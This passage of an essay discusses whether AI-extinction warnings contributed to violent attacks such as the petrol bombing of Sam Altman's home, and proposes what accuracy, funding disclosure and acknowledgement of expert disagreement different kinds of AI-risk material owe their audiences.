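In April 2026 a man threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and then tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters. Before the attack, the suspect told podcast reporters that AI would probably end the human race, according to Abrams. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that an online account in his name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Abrams also cites the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths. Its leader came from an online community where worry about AI is common, and later embraced violence as a way to stop AI. Abrams adds that the leader is not typical of that community.

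A belief that several suspects shared did not necessarily cause what they did. Abrams mentions a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 per cent of Americans said they were living in the end times. That would be about 100 million adults, almost none of whom attack anyone, so expecting an apocalypse cannot explain much by itself. According to Stop AI, the assault began with a quarrel over money. A small effect could still be serious, because a message that reaches millions of people could do serious harm by pushing only one of them towards violence. Kirchner's remark about criminal records shows how certainty of death could weaken ordinary reasons for restraint.

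Advocates can reply that they reject violence. Stop AI disavowed Kirchner, warned the police and alerted the AI companies. These actions are strong evidence that the group did not want anyone hurt, but they don't show that slogans such as "Stop AI or We're All Gonna Die!" had no influence on him. John Sherman, whose podcast had featured Kirchner, deleted the episode after Kirchner disappeared.

The people assigning blame also have interests. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers" for the attack on Altman's home. OpenAI would benefit if its critics softened their criticism. Altman himself signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and Abrams names the heads of several technology companies among those spreading apocalyptic ideas.

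The better remedy is to qualify the warning, not to keep quiet. If the danger is real, hiding it could lead to far more deaths than these attacks, and Abrams accepts that AI leaders must be open about the risks. Someone who hears that extinction is certain within a few years might conclude that ordinary rules no longer apply. That conclusion is harder to reach when the speaker says that experts disagree, that there may be time for lawful action, and that attacking people is wrong and would not stop AI development. A speaker can say all of this without giving a sceptic half the speaking time.

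### What each kind of material owes

Tillson says he is much less sure how far his argument applies outside teaching. One way to extend it is to ask how free people are to leave, whether they can tell someone is trying to persuade them, and how much time or space there is to explain the dispute.

| Material | Accuracy | Aims and funding | Statement of the dispute | Equal space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
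| University course | Required | Teacher's outside jobs and funders | Best opposing case on each disputed step | Roughly, on disputed steps only |
| Free course with a declared mission | Required | Before people apply | A sceptic's own text on the main disputed steps | Not required |
| Sponsored video | Required, including the title | Sponsor's name and purpose, early in the video | A sentence or two, with somewhere to read more | Not required |
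| Campaign leaflet | Required | Group's name, with main funders on its website | Required if it cites experts | Not required |

University teachers owe the most because they grade their students, who may need the course for a degree and have little chance to check the choice of readings. Barak met the duty to disclose by telling readers about his job at OpenAI.

People who apply for a free course like *AGI Strategy* can see that it is meant to get them working on AI safety, and they can drop out without a failing grade. The organisers are therefore entitled to spend most of the course on that work, but they still owe participants one or two readings by people who doubt the course's premise.

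Viewers of a sponsored video may have chosen it because they trust the presenter, so they need to know who paid for it. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) has funded 30 projects to make AI safety content and plans, according to its application form, to spend $100,000 a month. Most viewers would learn little from FLI's name alone, but if the presenter took a few seconds to say "Sponsored by a group that campaigns for limits on AI", they would know what slant to allow for.

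A leaflet has the least room, and its readers can usually tell that it is campaigning. A group that writes "We think AI could kill us all. Ring your MP" makes no claim about expert opinion, so it need not describe the disagreement among experts. "Experts warn that AI will kill us all" uses experts' authority but hides their disagreement. The group could instead write "Some leading AI researchers think AI could kill us all, and others disagree". An industry group whose leaflet says that experts see no danger should also acknowledge the disagreement. Messages that mention an objection without answering it tend to persuade slightly fewer people, so either group might lose a little support.
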